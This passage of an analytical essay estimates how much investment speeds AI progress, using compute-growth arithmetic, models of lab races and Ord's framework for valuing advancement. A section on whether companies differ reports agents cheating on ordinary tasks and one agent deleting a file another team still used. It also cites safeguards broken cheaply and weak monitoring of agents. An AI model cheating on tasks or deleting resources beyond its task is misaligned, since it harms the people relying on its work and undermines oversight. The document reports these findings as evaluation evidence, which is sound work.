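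Whitfill and colleagues use their result to forecast what happens if companies can't keep increasing compute at the same rate. They take OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its spending up to 2030 and assume that the 2029 to 2030 growth rate continues afterwards. On this path, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

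Harder milestones have longer delays because the industry reaches them later, after more time in the period of slow growth. These delays depend on γ staying constant. If γ instead falls as compute grows, which fits the data on the two families slightly better, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

These delays are long because the growth rate of compute changes, and the effect builds up every year. A single investor usually raises the level of compute by a fixed percentage without changing its growth rate. If funders as a group raised growth from 2.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year, a milestone five years away would arrive about two and a half months sooner. Raising compute by 4% once and keeping it 4% higher would bring the milestone forward by only about 16 days.

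### The δ/*g* rule

A short derivation gives the gain from a lasting rise in compute. Suppose research compute follows the path *C*₀ × e^(*gt*), where *g* is its logarithmic growth rate and *t* is time in years. An investor's money raises it by a fraction δ at every later date. The new path is:

(1 + δ) × *C*₀ × e^(*gt*) = *C*₀ × e^(*g* × (*t* + ln(1 + δ)/*g*))

This is the old path moved earlier by ln(1 + δ)/*g* years, or about δ/*g* when δ is small. If progress depends only on compute, every milestone also moves earlier by the same amount, once the algorithms have caught up.

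This derivation doesn't require γ to be constant. If returns to compute are weak, the extra compute achieves less, but so does the compute the industry would have added anyway, so the extra compute still saves the same number of days. In Gan's model of a lab near the end of AI development, research speeds up only with the square root of compute, and the result is still δ/*g* after a long enough time.

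Now suppose an investor adds $1 billion to an industry that spends $600 billion a year on compute. The figure is a round one. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and some of that pays for other things. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so *g* is ln 2.5, or 0.916. Then:

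δ/*g* = (1 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.0018 years

That is about two thirds of a day, or 16 hours. A single company spends much less. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Another $1 billion is 2% of that, and moves the company about eight days ahead. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the gain falls to about five days, because the company would have reached the higher level sooner without the extra money.

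| Base | Growth of compute per year | Gain from $1 billion | Gain from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, $1 trillion | 2.5-fold | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| Industry, $600 billion | 2.5-fold | 16 hours | 10 minutes |
| Frontier companies only, $300 billion | 2.5-fold | 32 hours | 19 minutes |
| One company, $50 billion | 2.5-fold | 8 days | 1.9 hours |
| One company, $50 billion | 4-fold | 5.3 days | 1.3 hours |

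These gains assume the money is fully additional. If the foundation puts $10 million into an oversubscribed round where its *a* is 0.02, the industry gains about 11 seconds instead of 10 minutes.

The extra money and the base must cover the same kinds of spending. The $600 billion includes chips that serve customers, so the calculation assumes that the company splits the extra $1 billion between research and serving customers in the same proportion as the rest of the industry. An evaluator who counts only research compute in the base must also count only the part of the investment that goes to research compute.

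The choice of base matters more than the precise growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements or to run less advanced models. If only frontier companies advance the frontier, the $300 billion row is more accurate than the $600 billion row. However, the eight-day gain applies to a single company, and it brings the frontier forward by eight days only if that company leads by enough that its own speed sets the pace.

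Money can move a company much further ahead if it comes early. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, compared with almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If FTX's investment left Anthropic with $300 million more, and Anthropic spent it over two years with half going to compute, it added $75 million a year to compute spending. Without it, Anthropic would have spent $358 million on compute in 2023. With compute growing fourfold a year, the extra money would put Anthropic about seven weeks ahead, provided the company stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. The same $75 million a year would move today's Anthropic ahead by about half a day.

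### When staff matter too

Whitfill and colleagues' main model counts only compute as an input to algorithmic research. In an appendix, they add human researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI in which staff account for about two thirds of the inputs and compute for one third. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because the research staff keeps growing.

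The same change makes the δ/*g* rule slightly overestimate the effect of extra money. If research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, and the extra money buys compute but no researchers, the 16 hours fall to about 13. Money that pays for both speeds up progress more, but experienced AI researchers are scarce, and a company that hires one often takes them from a competitor.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects the economy, investment can buy chips, research on chips or research on software. A better chip design helps only the chips that companies buy afterwards, but better software makes every existing chip more useful. Money for software research can therefore have an effect even when there are no more chips to buy. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' equation, GATE's equation for software progress counts all research spending, whether it pays for people or machines.

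### Scarce chips and power

The δ/*g* rule assumes that 1% more money buys 1% more compute, which is roughly true for one small buyer but not for the industry. New chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, according to a study that GATE cites. Until they open, more money mainly raises prices.

GATE represents this with a cost that rises faster the more compute the industry adds in a year. In its formula, the price of the last unit of new compute is:

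base price × (1 + κ × *x*)^(χ−1)

Here *x* is the year's new compute divided by the existing stock, κ measures how much fast expansion raises costs, and χ measures how steeply they rise. GATE considers values of χ above 2. For illustration, if κ is 0.5, χ is 3 and the industry adds twice its existing stock in a year, the last unit costs four times the base price and the average unit costs 2.3 times. An extra dollar then buys 58% as much compute as the average dollar, and the gain from $1 billion falls from 16 hours to about nine.

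GATE has a single planner who decides for the whole economy, so it can't show which company goes without chips when another buys more. As in a funding round, the effect of a purchase depends on who responds to the change in price. Only the chipmakers' response adds to the world's supply:

new share of the purchase = chipmakers' response ÷ (chipmakers' response + other buyers' response)

Suppose a 1% higher price leads chipmakers to deliver 0.2% more chips this year and other buyers to purchase 0.8% fewer. Then 80% of the chips bought with the $1 billion would otherwise have gone to other buyers, and the industry gains about three hours. The company that bought the chips still gains nearly eight days. This calculation and the one from GATE account for the same shortage, so an evaluator should use only one.

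The effect also depends on what the displaced chips were doing. If a frontier company outbids an advertising business, frontier research speeds up even though the world has no more chips, but if it outbids another frontier company, most of the gain cancels out. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use suggest that frontier companies could still take plenty of compute from other uses at the end of 2025, but this may not last. In Epoch AI's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five.

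Prices suggest supply was tight for much of 2026. According to the same Epoch AI estimates, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That deal gave Anthropic a large amount of compute, but much of it already existed and had served a competitor.

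Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long ones. Anthropic could pay these prices because it had so much money, which suggests that chips limited it more than cash did.

Electricity is harder to move between buyers than chips are. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front by Epoch AI's estimate, so $1 billion builds about 26 megawatts if a suitable site exists. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says a site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, and that different developers already control the best sites. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's project used five sites from several developers. The analysis concludes that finance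 is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a project Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion.

This evidence applies best to the largest companies, which can sign long contracts and get Google or Broadcom to guarantee part of the debt. A new lab with no revenue can't borrow on those terms and may only be able to get chips through an investor. If chip rental prices keep falling as they did in early December 2026, money will again buy more compute, and the share of each purchase that is new could rise.

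### How a boom builds later supply

Extra demand for chips can increase supply more over several years than it does at first. When orders exceed supply, chipmakers have a reason to build factories, and power companies have a reason to add grid connections. In the earlier example, chipmakers delivered 0.2% more chips for each 1% rise in price. If they can deliver 2% more once new factories open, the share of a purchase that comes from new supply rises from 20% to about 71%, and a lasting $1 billion in extra spending speeds up AI progress by about 11 hours instead of three.

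Similarly, early loans can make later borrowing cheaper. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe their $35 billion loan for Anthropic's chips as the first deal in a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If borrowers repay the first loans on time, later lenders have a record to examine and may charge less.

It is less clear whether any one investor deserves credit for this. Chipmakers plan factories around forecasts for the whole industry, and $10 million is too small to appear in them. The effect matters for a very large investor, or for a group whose shared enthusiasm keeps a boom going. A boom can also end with lenders losing money on empty data centres and refusing to finance new ones, which would reverse some of the earlier gain.

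### Money that a company spends once

Most investors buy shares once, but the δ/*g* rule describes a lasting rise in compute. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. An investment of $1 billion in the first year must therefore grow to $1.7 billion in the second and $2.9 billion in the third to remain 1/600 of that spending. The 16 hours cost $5.6 billion over three years, and more after that.

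If the company spends the $1 billion only once, the gain fades. Suppose it buys chips that add 1/600 to the industry's computing power. GATE assumes that chips lose about 30% of their usefulness a year through wear and obsolescence, while the industry's compute grows 2.5-fold. After one year, the chips add only 28% as much relative to the industry's compute as they did at first (0.7 ÷ 2.5), and the gain has fallen from 16 hours to between four and five. After two years, it is a little over an hour. Rented chips add nothing once the contract ends. The benefit of any better algorithms the company found in the meantime lasts longer, but it also fades in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because later, larger experiments would soon have led to the same algorithms.

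A one-off investment can still cause a lasting rise if it helps the company grow. A better model brings in more customers, and the company can use their payments to buy more chips for training the next model. This seems to have happened at Anthropic, which is a reason to treat FTX's money as closer to lasting than to one-off. Companies with plenty of cash and a long queue of customers have less to gain from one more investment.

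### Lags and thresholds

Money also takes time to become computing power. Epoch AI assumes that one or two quarters pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. In the Anthropic deal, lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the machines arrive. The company must then run experiments and train a model.

Money invested later is a smaller fraction of a larger industry. After two years of 70% annual growth, the $600 billion base is about $1.7 trillion. An additional $1 billion a year that starts then and grows at the same rate as the industry brings later milestones forward by about five and a half hours instead of 16. It has no effect on milestones the industry reaches in those two years.

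Research also moves in steps. A company may need $5 billion to begin its next training run, and an extra $10 million will usually make no difference to the start date. But if nobody knows how far the company is from its target, there is roughly a 1 in 500 chance that the $10 million is enough to reach it. If that lets the run start 30 days sooner, the average gain is 30 ÷ 500 days, or about 1.4 hours for that company. Thresholds therefore replace a small, steady effect with a small chance of a large one, without necessarily changing the average. If an investor knows that the company already has the $5 billion, the chance is close to zero.

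### If AI speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI can't speed up its own research unless it gets more compute. In their main model, even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. They say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

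The assumption was easier to accept in 2025. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it "may imminently" reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI. This doesn't yet refute the assumption, because AI systems doing research could speed up a lab considerably and still run short of chips for experiments. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

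If AI begins to drive its own progress, extra compute may speed things up by fewer days. Suppose AI researchers double the growth rate of time horizon without any more compute. A lasting $1 billion would still lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage, but the same gain would take half as long without the money. The money would therefore bring progress forward by eight hours instead of 16, though each hour would contain twice as much progress as before.

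Money spent before the acceleration could have a more lasting effect. If extra compute lets an AI system begin to improve itself 16 hours earlier, everything that follows also comes 16 hours earlier. This holds even if the company spends the money only once, provided that progress from then on depends on how capable the AI already is and not on the growth of compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, the same lead would shrink as the industry added chips. An evaluator who thinks self-improvement is likely to begin soon should therefore count more of a one-off investment as a permanent gain, though the gain would still be hours or days for each $1 billion.

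## How rival AI companies respond

When an investor speeds up one AI company, its rivals may race harder, give up, copy its results or lose staff to it. The factor *r* adjusts the investment's effect on the speed of the whole industry for these responses. Suppose a lasting investment of $1 billion would bring progress forward by 16 hours if rivals carried on as before. If they respond by adding half as much research as the company does, *r* is 1.5 and the gain is 24 hours. If the company builds its new team largely by hiring from them, *r* might be 0.6 and the gain less than 10 hours.

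### Deliberate and automatic responses

A company that sees a competitor pull ahead can move compute from serving customers to research, or spend less time testing its models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development, though an idealised experiment is only weak evidence about how company boards behave. A company may also decide that it can't catch up and spend its money on something else. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that older economic models of research races include both laggards that overtake the leader and laggards that become discouraged.

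Rivals can copy a leader's advances without changing their own strategy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries in which the follower closes about 11% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. If an investor moved the leader ahead by a fixed amount, copying alone would give the follower about 72% of that amount within a year. In the same scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. These figures rest on assumptions about how fast a follower catches up, not on measurements. They suggest that funding a leader also helps the companies behind it, while funding a follower may not advance the frontier at all.

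Hiring has the opposite effect when it takes researchers from rivals that can't replace them. If a company uses new money to hire 20 researchers, and 15 come from such rivals, the industry gains only five, so *r* for this part of the spending is 0.25. The same applies to chips, but an evaluator who has already reduced *s* because the company outbid its rivals for chips should not reduce *r* for the same reason.

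Rivals will not change their plans over a $10 million share purchase they never hear about, so their deliberate responses matter mainly for large investments and new companies. Copying and hiring can matter even for small investments.

### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models why labs race and how much faster they go as a result. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for research on more capable models. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

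Two forces make labs go faster than they would under a common rule. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together. But if every lab finishes a month earlier, nobody's chances change. The second force is the *hazard externality*, the part of the catastrophe risk from a lab's speed that falls on others. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

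Gan combines these forces in a hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by at least:

*n* × *d* + *k* × (*n* − 1) × π

Here *n* is the number of labs, *d* is the monthly discount rate, *k* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, a *d* of 0.25%, a *k* of 7.5% and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that binds every lab, the whole hazard counts and no lab gains a head start, so the hurdle is just *d*, or 0.25%. Racing labs therefore need 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as labs bound by the rule.

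| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

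The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the 50% research share. The paper then sets *k* so that racing labs choose that share. Of the two durations, only the 69 months is a result of the model. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months. The calibration fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 11.8%, because no value of *k* then leads labs to choose 50%.

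### Splitting the gap between the two forces

In this scenario, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share of that reduction that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If each lab is first made to count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then contributes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%.

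| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the race for the prize and labs' disregard for some of the danger they create strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take bigger risks to win the prize. Weakening either force can therefore achieve much of what weakening both would. At the lower level of risk, the race accounts for less than half of the gap on average, so the evidence doesn't support blaming it alone.

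In this model, copying can even slow the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is a limiting case, because real open-source releases come late and leave out private research. Gan also leaves out the foreign rivals who would read these releases.

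### Diminishing returns to research

Cutting research delays the end of takeoff by less than one might expect. If *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, and *m* is the length of the takeoff period in months, Gan's arrival-date formula with the baseline numbers becomes:

2^(*m*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 50%, *m* is 18 months. At 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, which makes *m* 22.1 months, so halving research adds only 4.1 months. Halving it again, to 12.5%, gives 26.6 months. The delays are small because research speeds up only with the square root of compute, and because a slower lab has more compute when it reaches the later stages, since its supply doubles every six months.

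Extra money has a similarly modest effect. If a lab had 2% more research compute throughout takeoff, it would finish about 3.4 days sooner. The δ/*g* rule from the previous section gives 5.3 days for the same growth rate because it assumes the extra compute has had time to take full effect.

Taken literally, though, the model implies that investing in an existing lab wouldn't speed it up at all. Each lab has already chosen how fast to go, so it would use any extra compute to serve customers. The model leaves out that real labs spend revenue from customers on research. It is therefore a better guide to what changes a lab's incentives than to the effect of an extra dollar of investment.

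### When one lab speeds up, slows down or joins

When one lab speeds up slightly, its rivals may either speed up or slow down. A lab that falls behind has less to lose from a catastrophe, which makes it more willing to take risks, but going faster also improves its chance of winning the prize by less. In Gan's model with *n* labs, the first effect is stronger and rivals speed up only if the prize is worth more than *n* × (*n* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not.

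With three labs, the threshold is 3, which is exactly Gan's baseline ratio, so rivals don't respond to a small change and *r* is 1. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival always speeds up.

Rivals respond more clearly when a lab slows down sharply. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. It would still be a large reduction for one company to achieve, but the company would have to give up nearly all its capability research.

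Adding a lab has a larger effect than adding money. A fourth lab shortens takeoff from 18 months to 14.6. If a foundation's investment raised the chance of a fourth lab by one percentage point, takeoff would be about a day shorter on average. This assumes that the new lab brings its own compute and that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

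### Why other models disagree

Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and a shared risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability passes it. If the risk is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

(1 − *w*) × (α − β) and (1 − *w*) × α

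Here *w* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. When the danger is below the lower cut-off, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. When it is above the upper cut-off, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing course. Between the two, both racing and restraint are possible. If α is 2, β is 1 and *w* is 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *w* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms slow down.

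In the cautious equilibrium, a leader at the safety threshold advances only as fast as safety does while its rival catches up. Money that helps the rival catch up sooner doesn't move the frontier, so *r* could be close to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result in its model, where even an enormous danger does not slow the race because the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's choice between waiting and deploying.

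Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simpler model, which they published in a journal in 2016. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the probability of disaster is:

1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions, *e* measures how much teams mind losing to each other, and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving *e* lowers the figure for three teams to 33%. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak, reckless winner becomes less likely.

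The two models also disagree about whether seeing rivals' progress reduces risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams face a 75% risk if they learn each other's capabilities, up from 67%, because close competitors cut more corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay before a rival's progress becomes visible makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that poor monitoring can turn a race into a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop. Visibility helps when firms can respond to what they see, which seems closer to how the real industry works than choosing a safety level only once.

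Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more resources for firms always speed up progress, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources can allow more safety work as well as more speed, so an investment could bring AI sooner and still make it safer.

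For a $10 million investment in an established lab, none of this gives a strong reason to move *r* far from 1. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 seems reasonable, with lower values if the lab uses the money mostly to hire staff from rivals. For an investment that determines whether a lab exists, it is better to compare the industry with and without that lab than to rely on one multiplier.

### Funding a more careful competitor

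Some investors accept that their money speeds up AI but hope it strengthens a more careful company. Such a company could develop safety methods that others copy. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that AI companies do too little safety research partly because much of the benefit goes to their rivals, so a company willing to do this research anyway would help them all. It could also make restraint easier for others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too.

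A careful company might also change policy. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Later that month five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

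The main objection is that a careful company is still another racer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Gan's numbers show how hard it could be for a new lab to make up for this:

| Industry | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Two racing labs and one that does almost no capability research | 57% |
| Two racing labs and one that limits capability research to 10% | 68% |
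| Three racing labs, each with 25% of compute for safety | 54% |
| Three racing labs, each with 5% for safety | 75% |

If the careful lab is a third lab added to two existing ones, the risk is slightly higher than with two labs, even if the new lab shows extreme restraint. Persuading all three to devote five times as large a share of their compute to safety only roughly cancels the added risk. But if a third lab would have existed anyway, making it careful lowers the risk by up to 18 points, and getting the other labs to match the share of compute it devotes to safety lowers it by 21. The comparison between two and three labs depends partly on Gan's choice to divide the same hazard among the labs, however many there are. Even so, the most important thing for an investor to find out is probably whether the careful company replaces a less careful one or operates alongside it.

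### Do the companies actually differ?

The case for a careful competitor also fails if its models are no safer than anyone else's. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

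Two other comparisons used older models. The UK's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures what it costs an attacker to get past a model's safeguards against misuse. The Gray Swan figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

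| Developer | Cheating, Gray Swan | Cheating, UK institute | Safeguards, FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 11.4% to 14.1% | Held |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 9.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | Held |
| Google | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | – | Broke for under $300 |
| SpaceX | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – | Broke for under $300 |

OpenAI and Anthropic do much better than the others on both Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's tests, so differences between developers can be large. But the two Google models differ from each other by more than Google's better model differs from Grok, so the developer is a poor guide to how any one model will perform. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in the UK tests and more in Gray Swan's, so the evidence doesn't single out Anthropic. CyberScoop reports that the UK researchers found no link between cheating and capability,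 and attributed cheating to training and alignment techniques. If they are right, companies can reduce cheating by changing those techniques.

Test scores are weak evidence of how a company behaves when caution would hurt its business. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) bears more directly on this. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July, but its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

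Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed several lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Disclosing these failures counts in Anthropic's favour. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in allowing outside scrutiny through the pilot assessment that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Without equally detailed disclosures from each company, Anthropic's lapses can't show whether it is more or less careful than its rivals.

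### Evidence that would settle the argument

The strongest evidence for funding a careful competitor would be that rivals adopted its safety practices soon after it did, having shown no sign of planning to. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so researchers could record who introduced each one and how quickly the others followed. The case for funding would also be stronger if the company had delayed a profitable model for safety reasons and its rivals had not rushed to take its customers.

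The objection would gain support if rivals shortened their testing after the careful company's releases, or if the company dropped its own commitments when it fell behind. Investors' records are also relevant, because the company probably added a competitor if most of its early backers would otherwise have funded no AI lab, but probably replaced one if they would have funded another lab with weaker safeguards.

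## Arriving sooner versus ending up somewhere different

Speeding up AI progress by a day is a small gain if humanity reaches a better future a day sooner and its end date stays the same, but a small loss if the end also comes a day sooner. An investment that changes which future humanity reaches, rather than just when, could matter far more, but only if the change lasts.

### The future as an area

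In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future as a curve whose height at any moment is the value humanity produces per year. The area under the curve is therefore the total value of the future, which equals the average height multiplied by the number of years humanity lasts.

Value could mean happiness minus suffering, but it could also include art, knowledge or nature. Ord only needs value to be something that can be roughly measured and added up across years, which rules out some ethical theories, such as one that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. He gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one.

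Suppose humanity will last another 10,000 years, producing 1 unit of value a year now, 10 a year at the end, and 8 a year on average. The whole future is then worth 80,000 units. These numbers are illustrative, and Ord thinks the future could be vastly larger. An *advancement* moves the whole curve of value over time earlier by *A* years. A *speed-up* makes everything from now on happen *k* times as fast. A *gain* adds a fixed amount *g* to the value of every year, and an *enhancement* multiplies the value of every year by *k*.

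| Change | Effect on total value | Example | Result in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | *A* × (final − present) | 1 year sooner | +9 |
| Advancement, end comes forward too | −*A* × present | 1 year sooner | −1 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | (final − average) × (1 − 1/*k*) × length | 1% faster | +198 |
| Speed-up, end comes forward too | −average × (1 − 1/*k*) × length | 1% faster | −792 |
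| Gain | *g* × length | 0.01 units more a year | +100 |
| Enhancement | (*k* − 1) × average × length | every year 1% better | +800 |

Here "present", "final" and "average" are heights of the curve, and "length" is the number of years humanity lasts. An advancement is the only change in the table whose value doesn't grow with length. If humanity lasted 10 million years instead of 10,000, a one-year advancement would still be worth 9 units, while a 1% enhancement would be worth 800,000.

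The value of preventing extinction also scales with the size of the future. In the 10,000-year example, raising the chance of surviving the near future by one percentage point adds 800 units, so a one-year advancement is worth no more than a 1-in-9,000 improvement in that chance. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, Ord puts the equivalent improvement at about one in a million.

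### How a year sooner can be a loss

The formulas for an advancement come from comparing two slices of the curve. A world that jumps ahead by *A* years skips *A* years at about the present level, losing *A* × present. It then follows the rest of the original path and reaches the old endpoint *A* years early. If the end date is fixed, it gains another *A* years at about the final level, so the net effect is *A* × (final − present). If the end also comes *A* years earlier, the world gains no extra years at the final level, so the net effect is a loss of *A* × present.

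The shape of the curve in between makes no difference, because both worlds pass through the same middle section. The formulas are approximate, but if value changes by less than 5% a year, they estimate each slice to within 5% for advancements of up to a year.

A lasting $1 billion a year of extra AI spending would bring AI progress forward by 16 hours. If everything else also advanced by 16 hours and the end date stayed fixed, the gain would be worth as much as six extra days of the whole world's present life (16 hours × 9). If the end date also came 16 hours sooner, the world would lose 16 hours.

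Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives examples of both kinds of ending. The death of the sun or an asteroid impact would come on the same date however advanced humanity was. A war fought with a new weapon would probably come sooner if someone invented the weapon sooner. Ord doesn't try to say which kind is more likely.

An evaluator can still use probabilities. If *q* is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected value of an advancement is:

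*A* × (*q* × final − present)

Advancing progress has positive expected value when *q*, the chance that humanity's end comes at a fixed date, is greater than present ÷ final. If the final years are 10 times as good as the present, *q* must be above 10%. Taking the value of one year at the present level as a unit, a one-year advancement gains 2 units if *q* is 30% and loses half a unit if *q* is 5%. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. But it makes *v*, the value of AI progress arriving a day sooner, depend on guesses about how good the last years of human history will be and what will end them.

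Some dangers don't fit the distinction between arriving sooner and ending up somewhere different. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates *state hazard*, which builds up each month the world spends at a given level of AI capability, from *step hazard*, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. Moving faster reduces the time spent in a dangerous state but doesn't change the number of steps.

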